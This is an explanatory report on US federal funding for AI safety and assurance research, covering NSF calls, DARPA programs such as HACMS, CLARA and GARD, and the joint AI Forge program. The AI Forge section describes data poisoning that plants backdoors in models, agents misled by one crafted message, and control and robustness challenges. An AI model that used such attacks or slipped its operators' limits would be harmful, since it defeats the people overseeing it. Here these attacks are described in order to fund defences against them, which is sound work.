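The 12 calls in NSF's *August 2026 Notices of Funding Opportunity for Foundational Research* (2026) total over $1.5 billion, but they include calls for biology, chemistry, astronomy and other sciences, so they add less for safety researchers than that total suggests. Only one, Expeditions in Computing, comes from the computing directorate. The engineering directorate has a call that also covers computing systems, and NSF's *Electrical, Communications, and Computing Systems (ECCS)* accepts proposals at any time. Mathematicians interested in proof can apply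 to a separate call for the mathematical sciences.

NSF's *Expeditions in Computing (Expeditions)* (2026) does not mention safety, verification or trustworthiness. Its closest topic is a request for mathematical theories of how systems learn, generalize and "can be interpreted", which clearly fits research on transparency. The call also mentions "behavioral steering", but as part of research inspired by neuroscience, so the phrase may not refer to keeping AI within safe limits. NSF says that its list of topics is not exhaustive, so a safety project is eligible, but applicants would have to persuade reviewers that safety is among the most ambitious problems in computing.

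An Expeditions project can receive up to $15 million over seven years, and NSF expects to make two to four awards in each competition. Preliminary proposals are due on December 2, 2026, and only teams that NSF invites can submit full proposals the following July. NSF tells applicants to plan for a start about 11 months later, in mid-2028, when the AI models described in their preliminary proposals may be obsolete.

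Funding for the full seven years is also conditional. Reviewers visit each project in its second and fifth years to decide whether it should continue, and awards may include a clause that lets NSF end them for its own convenience. A project on the long-term behavior of learning systems would benefit from the extra time, but a small team with one promising verification method would do better to apply to Future CoRe.

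The X-Labs topic on AI for physical systems offers the most money for work on machines. NSF launched X-Labs in May 2026 to fund independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs, and plans to spend $1.5 billion on it over a decade. According to ExecutiveGov, the physical-systems topic focuses on groups of machines that learn together, AI that runs on the machine itself, robots inspired by living things, and training data that reflects the variety of the real world. None of these areas, and none of the grounds ExecutiveGov lists for rejecting a proposal, specifically concerns safety, verification or trustworthiness.

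Some of the rules could still help safety researchers. NSF will reject simulation-only work unless the team has a plan to transfer it to real machines. Training data that includes fog and wet leaves could make the shuttle's sensors more reliable, although it would not show how often they fail.

NSF pays X-Labs teams when they meet milestones, so a team could propose a safety test as a milestone. For example, NSF might release the next payment only after the team shows that its fallback controller stops a robot in time in 1,000 staged encounters. Such a test could produce stronger evidence than an ordinary grant, which usually does not tie each payment to a test. A team would have to meet this kind of milestone only if it negotiated one with NSF.

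| Call | Closest subjects | Maximum award | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future CoRe | Verification of software and hardware; AI in physical machines; effects and risks of computing | $1 million over four years | Target date of February 4, 2027 |
| Expeditions in Computing | Theories of how systems learn and can be interpreted | $15 million over seven years | Preliminary proposals due December 2, 2026 |
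| X-Labs, AI for physical systems | Robotics, sensing and real-world training data | $1.5 million for the first stage, then up to $50 million a year | Proposals due January 7, 2027 |

### A dedicated program or a broad call?

A dedicated program reserves money for its subject. SLES and Formal Methods in the Field together had planned budgets of $20.5 million a year. To receive the same amount from Future CoRe, researchers on these subjects would have to win about 7% of its money, competing with everyone from network engineers to computing education specialists. They might win more, but NSF has not set a minimum. While the two programs were running, formal-methods researchers could also apply to NSF's general computing programs, so the dedicated money was additional.

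Dedicated programs also affect how reviewers judge a proposal. SLES reviewers had to ask whether a team's safety claim was precise and whether its evidence would support it. Future CoRe uses only NSF's two general criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts. If one team proposes to halve a robot's error rate and another proposes to establish how often the robot fails, the first may look like greater progress under the general criteria, even though the second could matter more to someone deciding whether to let the robot work near children.

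A third benefit is the community that forms around a program. Formal Methods in the Field required every research project to send representatives of both fields to an annual meeting. The 2025 SLES workshop produced a shared research agenda. A researcher with a Future CoRe grant can go to conferences, but those tend to bring together people who already work on the same subject.

The main argument for broad calls is that a narrow program can exclude good research. SLES turned away work on attacks, and Formal Methods in the Field rejected strong advances that benefited only one of the paired fields, while Future CoRe has neither rule. Its yearly schedule also suits a fast-changing subject, because a researcher with a new idea doesn't have to wait for NSF to design a program around it.

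Broad calls also reduce paperwork. When NSF created Future CoRe, it dropped the required collaboration plan and the extra review criteria, award conditions and reports. In August 2026, NSF described its newest calls as shorter, fewer in number and easier to navigate. This should help small universities that cannot afford specialist staff to study the rules of dozens of programs. But some of the deleted paperwork was useful. A collaboration plan, for example, makes a verification specialist and a roboticist decide in advance how they will work together, so they can find out early if they want different things.

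The flexibility of NSF's X-Labs initiative can also leave applicants unsure of the terms. *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility, but leaves key questions unanswered*, in R&D World, reports that NSF officials answered many questions about ownership, milestones and selection by saying they would work out the details with each team. Less than a month before a proposal deadline, NSF had not yet written the criteria for choosing which teams would advance to the main stage. An experienced laboratory with lawyers can handle this uncertainty more easily than a new research group.

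Funding reserved for a topic ends when its program does. SLES closed after two proposal deadlines, whereas NSF plans to accept Future CoRe proposals every year. A dedicated program can also tempt researchers to relabel existing projects.

The case for reserving some money is stronger for safety research. Companies neglect the subject, as the 2025 workshop report observed, and reviewers may too, because evidence that a system is unsafe can look less impressive than a new capability. To correct this, NSF could reserve a modest share of Future CoRe for safety and ask reviewers of those proposals the questions about evidence that it used in SLES. It would not need a separate program for every branch of the subject, and researchers would keep the simpler application process and the freedom to combine subjects.

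NSF may soon be able to test such an arrangement. On October 8, 2026, it announced an Office of Metascience to study how researchers respond to new methods of review and funding. NSF could reserve money for safety in some review rounds but not others, then compare the proposals it receives. Several years later, it could compare how many of the funded methods people outside the original teams have used.

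## How does DARPA run research on assured AI?

DARPA hires several teams to work on one problem, gives them numerical targets and pays other specialists to check the results. It can stop funding a team at the end of each phase. The agency used this approach to build verified software for drones before trying it on machine learning.

### HACMS: a helicopter that testers could not hijack

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) ran for about five years from 2012 and aimed to build vehicle software that attackers could not take over. The teams worked on a small quadcopter, on cars and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The program dealt with ordinary software, not machine learning.

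The helicopter's software ran on seL4, the operating system core that has been proved correct. The proof shows, among other things, that seL4 keeps programs apart, so engineers could divide the software into separate compartments. They rebuilt the parts that mattered most for control and left some ordinary software, including a Linux system that handled a camera, in a compartment of its own. An attacker who took over the camera software could reach the flight controls only through the few channels that the engineers allowed.

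DARPA hired professional security testers to attack the vehicles. They easily took control of the original quadcopter but found no way into the rebuilt one, even though DARPA gave them its design and source code. On the helicopter, they started with full control of the camera's compartment, far more access than a real attacker would normally have. Over about six weeks they crashed software inside the compartment, but they could not break out of it or disturb the flight.

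Much of the system was unverified, including the Linux software. The proofs assumed that the processor worked as its manual described. They did not cover radio jamming, false satellite-navigation signals, or map errors that could send a helicopter into a hill even if its software were perfectly secure.

The HACMS proofs rule out particular kinds of flaw in particular pieces of code. For the rest of the vehicle, the evidence is that skilled people failed to break it in the time they had. These testers had not built the software, but DARPA paid both them and the developers. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* is therefore too broad when it says the agency's tools can "prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities" and cites HACMS as the proof of concept.

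### The parts of a program

To start a DARPA program, a manager has to answer the Heilmeier questions, a list of eight named after a former director. They include what the project is trying to do, how people do it today, what is new in the approach, what it will cost and how anyone will know whether it worked. Small studies often come first. DARPA says its Strategic Technology Office, for example, gives priority to short projects that help a manager answer these questions.

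The manager then divides the problem into technical areas and invites separate proposals for each. One area might cover new algorithms and another the software that joins them. In an announcement for basic research, DARPA judges proposals first on scientific and technical merit, then on their contribution to the agency's mission, and last on whether the cost and schedule are realistic.

DARPA funds work in phases. The agreement usually commits the agency to a base period and gives it an option to fund the next one. If a team misses its targets or DARPA loses interest, the agency can leave the option unused without having to cancel anything. A standard NSF grant involves no comparable decision halfway through.

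Most programs also pay a separate team to repeat the experiments and measure the results, a practice called independent verification and validation. This is a strength because researchers who design both a method and its test can easily and unintentionally choose a test that makes the method look better than it is.

The phases discourage slower research, because a team that must show progress within 15 months will avoid ideas that need three years to produce a measurable result. Managers also serve limited terms, so a long program can outlast the person who designed it, and HACMS had three managers in turn.

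### Assured Autonomy

Assured Autonomy, launched in 2017, was DARPA's main attempt to apply formal methods to learning-enabled systems. Engineers traditionally certify a vehicle once, but DARPA wanted assurance to continue while the vehicle was in use, because its learned components and surroundings could change.

The program had technical areas for designing systems that are easier to verify, monitoring them in operation, building assurance cases that update themselves, and testing all of this on vehicles. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers normally write this document before the system is released.

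Suppose an underwater robot follows a pipe along the seabed. Its assurance case includes the claim that the robot will not hit the pipe, because its distance estimates are accurate to within half a meter in clear water. If the water turns muddy, a monitor detects that the sensor data no longer resemble the training data. The evidence for the half-meter figure no longer applies, so the software marks that part of the argument as unsupported and the robot backs away. In an ordinary assurance case, the claim would remain on paper without anyone noticing that it had become false.

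The test platforms included an underwater robot, ground vehicles and an aircraft from Boeing that taxied along a runway using a camera. A neural network estimated how far the aircraft was from the centerline, and a conventional controller steered. The taxiing task in the 2026 verification competition derives from this system.

Researchers from Boeing and the University of California, Berkeley, tested the aircraft in a flight simulator. They described runway conditions in Scenic, the language for generating road scenes, and had a program search for conditions that made the aircraft stray. In some runs it left the runway. They traced the failures to particular causes and retrained the network on examples of them, which removed several kinds of failure and improved the steering overall. They did not prove that the aircraft would stay on the runway.

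A team at the University of Pennsylvania tested the limits of formal verification on neural networks that steered a small racing car around a corner. The networks used lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The best verification tools at the time could handle about 40 beams, while a typical scan had 1,081, so the proofs covered only cars that used less than 4% of the sensor's beams. When the team drove the real car, the networks with better verification results drove more safely where the surroundings resembled the mathematical model. In other surroundings, faulty lidar readings that the model left out caused problems.

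The racing car result is more informative because it confirms that a proof can predict how a physical machine behaves, and it measures the gap between what tools could verify in 2020 and what an ordinary sensor produces. Verifiers have improved a great deal since then.

### Four programs on narrower problems

The Explainable AI program (2017–2021) tried to give users reasons for a network's outputs without making the network less accurate. One common technique highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the answer. Several teams tested their explanations on people doing a task with the AI's help. The explanations helped more when the task was hard and when the AI was wrong, but they could also slow people down by giving them too much to think about. An explanation may also be convincing but wrong. If a highlighted patch covers both a pedestrian and the crosswalk beneath her, the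 user will probably assume that the network recognized the pedestrian, when it may have learned to detect crosswalks.

Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) dealt with inputs that an adversary designs to fool a neural network. Its most useful products were shared tools such as Armory, which lets researchers compare defenses by running the same attacks against each one. A defense that passes these tests can still fail, because an attacker who knows how it works can design a new attack for it. In 2024, DARPA said it was handing GARD's technology to the Defense Department's digital and AI office.

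Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) combines neural networks with logical reasoning. DARPA's practical goal for the program is an unaided surveillance mission in a crowded city. The system has to build a picture of who and what is there and update it as people and vehicles move.

DARPA seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI model can do through AI Quantified, a program from 2024. It separates guarantees about a specific problem, a class of problems, and broader natural groups of classes. For a chatbot, these might be adding 17 and 25, adding any two numbers, and arithmetic in general. Developers can already check the single sum by running the model. Guarantees at the broader levels would be far more valuable, because a benchmark score covers only the questions in the benchmark.

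### CLARA: learning with proofs inside

In February 2026, DARPA invited proposals for a program that tries to build logical proof into machine learning. The program's manager, Benjamin Grosof, sets out the plan in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026), starting from a trade-off between machine learning and automated reasoning. Machine learning works on many kinds of problems but is hard to check. Automated reasoning, in which a program draws conclusions from written rules, gives answers that people can check line by line, but it works on far fewer problems and can become very slow.

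According to DARPA's *CLARA* page, companies mostly add reasoning tools to a language model or similar model, which gives only weak assurance. The model typically sends requests to a separate reasoning program. CLARA's goal is to make reasoning part of the learning, both when the model trains and when it answers.

Grosof's example is DeepProbLog, an existing system that trains a neural network and a set of rules together. It can learn to add handwritten digits. Suppose, with invented figures, that the network gives the first digit an 80% chance of being a 3 and a 20% chance of being an 8. It gives the second a 90% chance of being a 5 and a 10% chance of being a 6. A rule states that the total is the sum of the two digits, so

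P(total = 8) = P(first is 3) × P(second is 5) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

The other possible totals are 9, 13 and 14, with probabilities of 0.08, 0.18 and 0.02.

A training example might give only the correct total, 8. The training program then adjusts the network to raise the 0.72, which it can do only by making the network more confident that the digits are 3 and 5. The rule thus passes a correction back to the network, which learns to read single digits even though nobody labelled them. Each answer also comes with a reason that a person can follow.

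A network verifier covers a whole set of inputs, whereas CLARA calls for an automatic proof of each answer. Grosof's example is a weapons system that must not choose a target too close to a school bus. A proof could list the rule, the distance and the network's label for each nearby vehicle. If the network had labelled the bus as a truck, every step of the proof could be valid and the system could still wrongly conclude that a target near the bus was allowed.

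DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) includes a question about how probable the military use of a school must be before a system could accept a school bus inside a target area. DARPA's reply asks for probabilities that come with information about their reliability, such as upper and lower bounds, but gives no threshold. A proof could not supply one, because the threshold depends on how commanders and lawyers weigh a mistake against a missed target.

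**Keeping the calculation small.** A system that reasons about 600 yes-or-no statements may need a separate probability for every combination of them. There are 2^600 combinations, more than 10^180. If the statements fall into 60 groups of ten, and the groups do not affect each other, the system needs only

60 × 2^10 = 61,440

probabilities. Grosof wants teams to exploit this kind of structure. The saving is enormous, but it depends on the groups really being independent. If a storm both blinds a camera and delays a supply truck, a system that keeps the two in separate groups will underestimate the chance of both happening at once. DARPA expects that learning the right structure from data will be one of the program's technical challenges.

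### Money, phases and targets in CLARA

Each team can receive up to $2 million for a 15-month first phase and an optional nine-month second phase. That averages at most $1 million a year, compared with $375,000 for the largest SLES grant. DARPA planned to use prototype agreements known as other transactions and to pay teams as they reached milestones, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. DARPA did not say in advance how many teams it would fund. DARPA (2026) amended the solicitation to move the proposal deadline to April 17 and the expected start to June 22. On that schedule, the first phase will end in September 2027.

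CLARA is a Disruption Opportunity, which DARPA describes in the parent announcement as a small program meant to find out whether a risky subject is ready for more investment. One of CLARA's two technical areas develops the new methods, and the other builds a shared software library so that the methods work together. No organization can win work in both areas. The targets below apply to the teams that develop methods.

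| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Full, with an error rate no higher than the best existing system's | Same |
| Kinds of AI combined | At least two, one from machine learning and one from reasoning | At least three, two of them from machine learning |
| Computing time | Polynomial when the system answers | Polynomial when it answers and when it trains |
| Reliability on combined tasks | Better than a conventionally built system, including on unusual cases | Same |
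| Training data needed for a new task | No target | Less than the best existing system needs |

The verifiability target allows a "fully verifiable" system to have an error rate, so a proof evidently does not guarantee that the answer is true. DARPA is asking that proofs not make the system less accurate.

"Polynomial" means that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This rules out methods whose time doubles with every added statement, but a team could still meet the target with software too slow for a battlefield or a hospital. If the time grew with the fifth power, for example, a problem twice as large would take 32 times as long.

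Teams choose their own subject, data and points of comparison, subject to checks by the independent evaluators. This is sensible for early research, because one test would not suit both medical advice and supply chains, but it also lets a team pick a field where the existing systems are weak. The evaluators partly guard against this by setting their own scenarios, which the teams must solve at two hackathons using one another's tools. One applicant worried that teams would tailor their methods to these scenarios, and DARPA replied that hackathon results were only part of one of six measures. That also limits the hackathons' value as a check. The prizes are also small, at no more than $60,000 for the two events combined, and only the best team at each event gets one.

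According to Grosof's slides, the evaluators may start early and build a general reasoning system for the teams to use. That would give them a stake in the work they judge, because it would depend on their software. A team that found the software inadequate would have to tell its own evaluators.

As evidence that rules can work in practice, Grosof cites a 2015 pilot that checked whether banks' transactions complied with a Federal Reserve regulation. He reports that it was about 1,000 times faster than the existing, mostly manual process and raised about a hundredth as many false alarms. Grosof led the pilot himself, and it shows the strength of written rules in a field that already consists of them. CLARA has to establish whether rules remain as clear when a neural network supplies the facts.

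### AI as the verifier's assistant: Intrinsic Market Resilience

Unlike CLARA, which seeks assurance for AI systems themselves, Intrinsic Market Resilience (IMR) uses AI to help people verify the rules of electronic markets. According to DARPA's *Intrinsic Market Resilience* page, the program will combine language models with rigorous analysis to find weaknesses that an adversary could exploit through a market's public interfaces, and to recommend repairs.

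The solicitation appeared on September 24, 2026, according to The Vanguard USA, which drew on DARPA's slides and answers to applicants. The program concerns actions that a market's rules permit or fail to prevent, not hacking in the usual sense or insider trading. DARPA's examples are the California energy crisis of 2000–2001, when traders created artificial shortages, and the "flash crash" of 2010, which it links to orders placed by people who never meant to carry them out.

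In an invented example of such a weakness, engineers want to check the conjecture that every order on a market's books can lead to a trade. The rules let a seller peg a price at one cent above the highest bid, and the exchange updates pegged prices before it matches buyers with sellers. When a buyer raises her bid to meet the price, the price rises by a cent and no trade happens. A reasoning program needs only this one buyer and one seller to disprove the conjecture. If the exchange matched orders before updating prices, the seller's order could trade. The engineers would then have to prove the conjecture for the new rules and check that the change did not harm ordinary traders.

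DARPA funded a preliminary study of the Nasdaq stock exchange. Researchers used public regulatory filings to model about 10% of Nasdaq's order processing, and conjectured that the order book contained only orders that could be executed. An automated reasoning program found counterexamples. A language model added assumptions so that the analysis did not stop at trivial flaws. The researchers then repaired the model by banning one unusual use of pegged orders, and proved the conjecture for the repaired model.

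The study is encouraging because the method found a problem in the rules of a real market and proved a fix. But the market model was written by hand. Under IMR, language models are supposed to produce market models from regulations and technical documents, according to Capital's *Pentagonul dezvoltă un sistem AI pentru protejarea piețelor financiare*, which cites a Business Insider interview with the program's manager, Matthew Wilding. The study did not test this harder step.

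IMR's main target is the share of conjectures that end in either a proof or a counterexample.

| Phase | Market | Target | Unresolved out of 200 conjectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chosen by the team | 70% | 60 |
| 2 | Chosen by DARPA | 80% | 40 |
| 3 | Informed by the organizations expected to use the tools | 95% | 10 |

The last phase should be much harder than the first because the target rises and the team no longer chooses the market. The three phases last 32 months, and proposals are due on December 7, 2026. Anyone who builds the tools cannot serve on the evaluation team.

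A team could reach 95% with conjectures that don't interest a regulator. The assumptions that the language model adds are a subtler danger. In the invented market, the assumption "no pegged orders arrive" would make the conjecture provable but hide the flaw that the engineers were looking for. The evaluators should count how many of the added assumptions an expert rejects.

IMR pairs a language model with a separate reasoning program, an arrangement similar to the one DARPA criticizes in CLARA. The two positions are compatible because market analysts can take weeks to examine a model and its assumptions before they change a rule, while a system that selects targets or treatments has to be right when it answers. Wilding acknowledged that attackers could use the same technology. A counterexample shows how to exploit the market until someone fixes the flaw.

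### What became of the results?

The verified software from HACMS has spread more slowly than one might expect from its test results. In February 2025, Albon (2025) reported in *DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* that DARPA was pressing the military to use its tools more. That June, eight years after the program ended, DARPA gathered more than 300 people from government, industry and universities to "kickstart a new market for formal methods" (DARPA, 2025).

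*DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques* (Daigle, 2025) reports that speakers at the June meeting came from organizations that already use formal methods, including Amazon Web Services, Sandia National Laboratories and the Air Force. That use is better evidence of the methods' practical value than DARPA's own statements, although it involves conventional software. DARPA's deputy director, Rob McHenry, made a much stronger claim, calling the day "the last day of the cyber-vulnerability era". Kathleen Fisher, who had started HACMS and by then led the office behind the meeting, described the tools as tried and true.

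She also announced seed money for defense contractors to try the tools, measure their effect and estimate the work needed to integrate them. Contractors would want those measurements before deciding whether to adopt formal methods, and DARPA was still paying to collect them.

The labor involved is one likely reason for the slow spread. The developers of seL4 spent roughly 20 person-years proving fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and a change to the code can break a proof. In 2023, DARPA launched a program called PROVERS to let ordinary software engineers build and maintain verified systems. According to DARPA (2023), an earlier project had shown that machine learning could help generate and repair proofs at large scale. In May 2026, the agency also asked for ideas on graduated levels of assurance, so that a project could choose one to suit its mission and budget (DARPA, *Levels of Resilience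 Through Formal Methods*, 2026).

For learning-enabled systems, the clearest legacy is software for other researchers. Assured Autonomy funded work on NNV and Scenic, and the 2026 verification competition provides independent evidence of what NNV can do. GARD's tools are also openly available. Reports of vehicles in service whose safety case depends on a proof about a learned component are much harder to find. Military secrecy could hide some, but the racing-car result suggests a simpler explanation, that the methods could not yet handle their sensors.

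There is even less public information about abandoned work. DARPA announces new programs and successful handovers, but has little reason to publicize a team whose contract option it did not exercise. Outsiders therefore see the successes without knowing how many attempts they took. If DARPA published every team's results against its phase targets, including those of the teams it dropped, other researchers could avoid repeating the failures. DARPA could easily start with CLARA, because it wants the program's software to be open and its data to be free of commercial secrets.

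## What is AI Forge, and how does it differ from a grant program?

AI Forge is a joint DARPA and NSF program that pays university teams to spend up to a year on AI problems that matter to the military and the intelligence agencies. Agencies and AI companies agree on the problems, and a nonprofit hires the universities as subcontractors. In an ordinary NSF grant program, researchers propose the problems and their universities receive the money directly.

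### From one sentence to fifteen challenges

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan. One sentence in it called for DARPA to lead a technology development program on AI interpretability, AI control systems and adversarial robustness, in collaboration with NSF and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 to turn those three subjects into research questions. According to *AI Forge*, DARPA's guide for applicants to the program, eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies took part. DARPA does not name the companies and lists no university researchers among the participants, although universities will lead all the projects.

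The guide appeared on June 1, 2026, with 15 challenges, five for each subject. DARPA plans to revise them every six months. The same day, it published a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), which asked universities about their capabilities but did not invite proposals. Each university had three weeks to submit a single response, authorized by a senior official. The request asked universities to rank the three subjects by interest, and to say whether they could handle classified work and had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days. The University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* (2026) gave faculty until June 16 to describe their achievements in at most 250 words, from which the research office chose what to include.

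The nearly 130 responses DARPA received show interest in the program but don't prove the "urgent, nationwide demand" that DARPA claims. A response could be no longer than eight pages and didn't commit the university to anything. DARPA was also using the responses to compile a list of interested institutions, and few research offices would want to be left off it.

### How a team gets the money

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the forum that brings together the agencies, companies and universities. GovSignals, a contractor, runs the forum's website and explains the procedure there in *About AI Forge*. Riverside Research sends the forum's members a call for ideas. Each team submits a five-page abstract that addresses one challenge. A Governing Council picks some teams to present at a Pitch Day and then chooses the winners. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning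 university for a 12-month "project venture", and at the end the team demonstrates its results to the council.

The table compares this with NSF's merit review, using SLES as the example where the rules vary between programs.

| | NSF merit review | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | Researchers, within a broad subject | Agencies and companies, in a list of challenges |
| Limit on applications | One per researcher at each deadline (SLES) | One per university in each cycle |
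| What the team submits | A 15-page project description (SLES) | A five-page abstract, then a pitch |
| Who judges | Outside experts advise and NSF staff decide | The Governing Council |
| Form and length of award | Grant of up to three or four years (SLES) | Subcontract of 12 months |
| Models and computing | The team usually arranges its own | Cloud access, separate from the main project budget |
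| At the end | Final report and public summary | Demonstration to the council |

The most important difference may be who does the judging. NSF's reviewers are mostly scientists who know the subject and can tell whether a method is new and likely to work. A council that represents the people who need the research can better tell whether anyone will use it, but it may also be more easily impressed by a confident presentation. GovSignals mentions a technical review of the abstracts but does not identify the reviewers or the council's members. The published procedure also does not include the independent evaluators that DARPA hires for most of its own programs, so the council may have to judge a demonstration that the team designed.

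Because each university can submit only one abstract, much of the competition happens inside the universities. An institution with 40 researchers in the field can submit no more ideas than one with two, so its administrators have to choose among their faculty by whatever rules they like. If two abstracts arrive from the same university, the forum will evaluate only the first valid one. The limit spreads the chances more evenly between large and small universities, but some of the best ideas at the largest ones will never reach the council. Researchers whose ideas aren't chosen can still join another university's team, since the forum doesn't limit how many abstracts may list the same person as a co-leader.

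A one-year project can test an idea quickly, and researchers can apply again about every six months. But a new doctoral student would barely have learned the subject before the money ran out. DARPA will also have revised the challenges twice by the time a project ends, and it may have dropped the one a team wants to keep working on.

For many researchers, the main attraction will be access to the largest models and the computers to run them. Few universities can afford either. In the first cycle, teams had to estimate how much computing or how many "model credits" they needed, and the forum set no fixed limit. Credits normally pay for a model's answers, but not access to the numbers inside it. To study a model from the inside, a team would need the agreement of the company that owns it or would have to use an openly released model instead. The forum has not published any terms for such agreements.

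### Has the program started?

The official sources seem inconsistent. In late October 2026, DARPA's program page still said that AI Forge "will establish a forum". Two months earlier, GovSignals' *AI Forge*, on the contractor's site, had said that "Cycle 1 is closed".

The forum almost certainly started in the summer, as planned. GovSignals has published answers to applicants' questions about the first call, including which visitor form a foreign researcher must complete. In the autumn, it also posted new challenges for a second cycle in *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* and promised a schedule for October 23. DARPA's page mostly repeats its June announcement, so most likely nobody had updated the wording.

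"Closed" probably means only that the deadline for abstracts had passed. In late August, the forum's site listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. Those institutions are probably the ones that answered DARPA's request in June, so 129 teams had not necessarily applied. No award appears to have become public by late October.

The award sizes are also less clear than the program's publicity suggests. In June, DARPA told universities to expect several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher". When the first call opened, the forum capped each project at $1.5 million, including salaries and university overhead but not cloud computing. The largest SLES grant was also $1.5 million, but a SLES team had up to four years to spend it.

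The only public figure for the whole program is $40 million, which appears in an October 8 statement about a new agreement between NSF and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age* reprints the statement, and MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE’s Genesis Mission* gives the same amount. The department did not say how many years the money covers or how much each agency will pay. If all of it went to projects at the first-cycle maximum, it would fund 26. That would make AI Forge twice the planned size of SLES, though some of the money may have to cover administration and computing.

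### What the challenges ask for

**Interpretability.** DARPA wants methods that let the people operating a system predict and explain its behavior. Its first challenge is to distinguish correlation from cause. Suppose a network labels pictures "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", and one of its internal units is active for 90% of the pictures the network labels "pedestrian". The unit might help produce the label, or it might respond to something that often appears near pedestrians, such as a crosswalk, without affecting the label.

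To find out, a researcher can set the unit's value to zero and run the same pictures again. If only 2% of the "pedestrian" labels change, the network hardly depends on the unit. If 60% change and the unit responds to crosswalks, the network has probably learned to use crosswalks as a clue. The researcher can then predict that it will often miss people who cross elsewhere, and check the prediction on new pictures. Researchers have done such experiments on small parts of models. DARPA asks for methods that work on large models in use, where thousands of units may act together and other units may make up for the one turned off.

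Another challenge concerns AI agents, which carry out long tasks by taking one action after another. An agent that plans supply flights might misread kilograms as pounds in its third step and overload an airplane in its fortieth. DARPA wants investigators to be able to find the cause without seeing inside the model. One approach is to replay the task with a single step corrected and see whether the failure disappears. Agents do not behave identically every time, so each correction needs several replays. Testing 40 steps with 20 replays each takes 800 runs. If the failure required two mistakes together, testing all 780 pairs of steps would take 15,600 runs. Practical tools will therefore need to identify the suspicious steps first.

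**Control.** DARPA wants "strong, verifiable evidence" that AI systems stay within their operators' limits.

**Adversarial robustness.** DARPA is concerned about attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful files in a model's training data. The files can create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only under certain conditions. Nobody can inspect every file in a training set gathered from the internet. DARPA also warns that a very small number of files may be enough regardless of the training set's size, in which case adding more clean data would not weaken the attack. It therefore asks for models that remain reliable even when some of their training data is bad.

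The second cycle has nine challenges, down from 15, and adds a fourth subject, AI assurance. Part of this subject comes from the original list, in which DARPA asked how anyone can check the scientific work of an AI system that knows more than human experts. The rest is about how to justify continued trust in a system as its conditions of use change, which was also the central idea of DARPA's Assured Autonomy program.

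### Evidence or proof?

DARPA uses the word "verifiable" throughout the June guide, mostly for evidence that someone else can check and seldom in a mathematical sense. For example, it wants verifiable records of what an agent did so that investigators can assign responsibility after a failure. It also wants robustness tests that other teams can repeat with the same result, because officials will rely on those tests when deciding whether to certify a system. DARPA does not explicitly request formal verification in any of the 15 challenges.

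Some of the requests do come close to it. One possible advance that DARPA lists under data poisoning is a way to "verifiably bound" the influence of suspect data. In simple cases this can be a real proof. Suppose engineers divide their training files into 101 groups by a fixed rule, train a separate model on each group and let the models vote on whether a picture shows a truck. Any file that an attacker adds lands in one group, so it can change one vote at most. If the models vote 70 to 31 for "truck", an attacker who added 19 files could reduce the margin only to

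70 − 19 = 51 against 31 + 19 = 50

Adding 19 files, whatever they contain, therefore cannot change the answer. But each model learns from only about 1% of the data, which makes it less accurate, and no company is likely to train 101 large language models to sell one. Voting also works poorly for long text, because two good answers rarely match.

In two challenges, DARPA goes further and asks for designs that are "provably" secure. One concerns groups of agents that must keep working together after an attacker has taken over some of them. Computer scientists proved decades ago that a group can reach agreement even if *f* members lie in any way, as long as it has at least 3*f* + 1 members. A group of ten can therefore tolerate three compromised agents, provided the other seven follow the rules. If all ten run on the same language model, one cleverly worded message could mislead them all, and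 the theorem would no longer apply.

AI Forge calls for proof where engineers can write down precise rules, and for repeatable tests elsewhere. NSF took a similar position in SLES, but DARPA's guide has no equivalent of the Safety Plan that SLES required of every team.

### What does the national-security framing cost?

DARPA argues that the military needs AI for life-and-death decisions, and that companies neglect the problems this raises because solving them brings no immediate profit. This argument has helped attract $40 million and the cooperation of eight leading companies, which a civilian program might have struggled to get. NSF's Erwin Gianchandani has defended the arrangement, saying it is "okay for those use cases to come from" defense and intelligence agencies, according to *A Wartime Budget Without an Innovation Strategy*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. The article also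 notes that the White House's 2027 budget request would cut NSF's budget from $8.8 billion to $4 billion while greatly increasing defense spending. Safety research may then be easier to fund if the military wants it.

Much of the research would be useful to civilians too. A hospital's model is as vulnerable to poisoned data as an army's, and a bank that uses AI agents also needs to know why one of them failed. The military framing affects the assumptions behind the challenges more than their topics. In the June guide, DARPA assumes that some systems must act faster than people can oversee them. It also treats letting a system keep learning in the field as worth the risk, and asks only how to make that learning secure. A researcher who wants to study whether such systems should learn in the field at all would have trouble fitting that question into the challenge. None of the 15 challenges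 addresses how a system's errors affect different groups of people.

So far, secrecy is less of a problem than one might expect. The projects must qualify as fundamental research, a category meant for work that scientists ordinarily publish. The forum also wants teams to release their results under permissive open-source licenses, which let anyone reuse them. Many grants require less openness. But DARPA asked universities whether they could do classified work, so a promising project could continue in secret after its first year. Companies could also object if a team wanted to publish a weakness in one of their models, and the forum has not explained who would settle the dispute.

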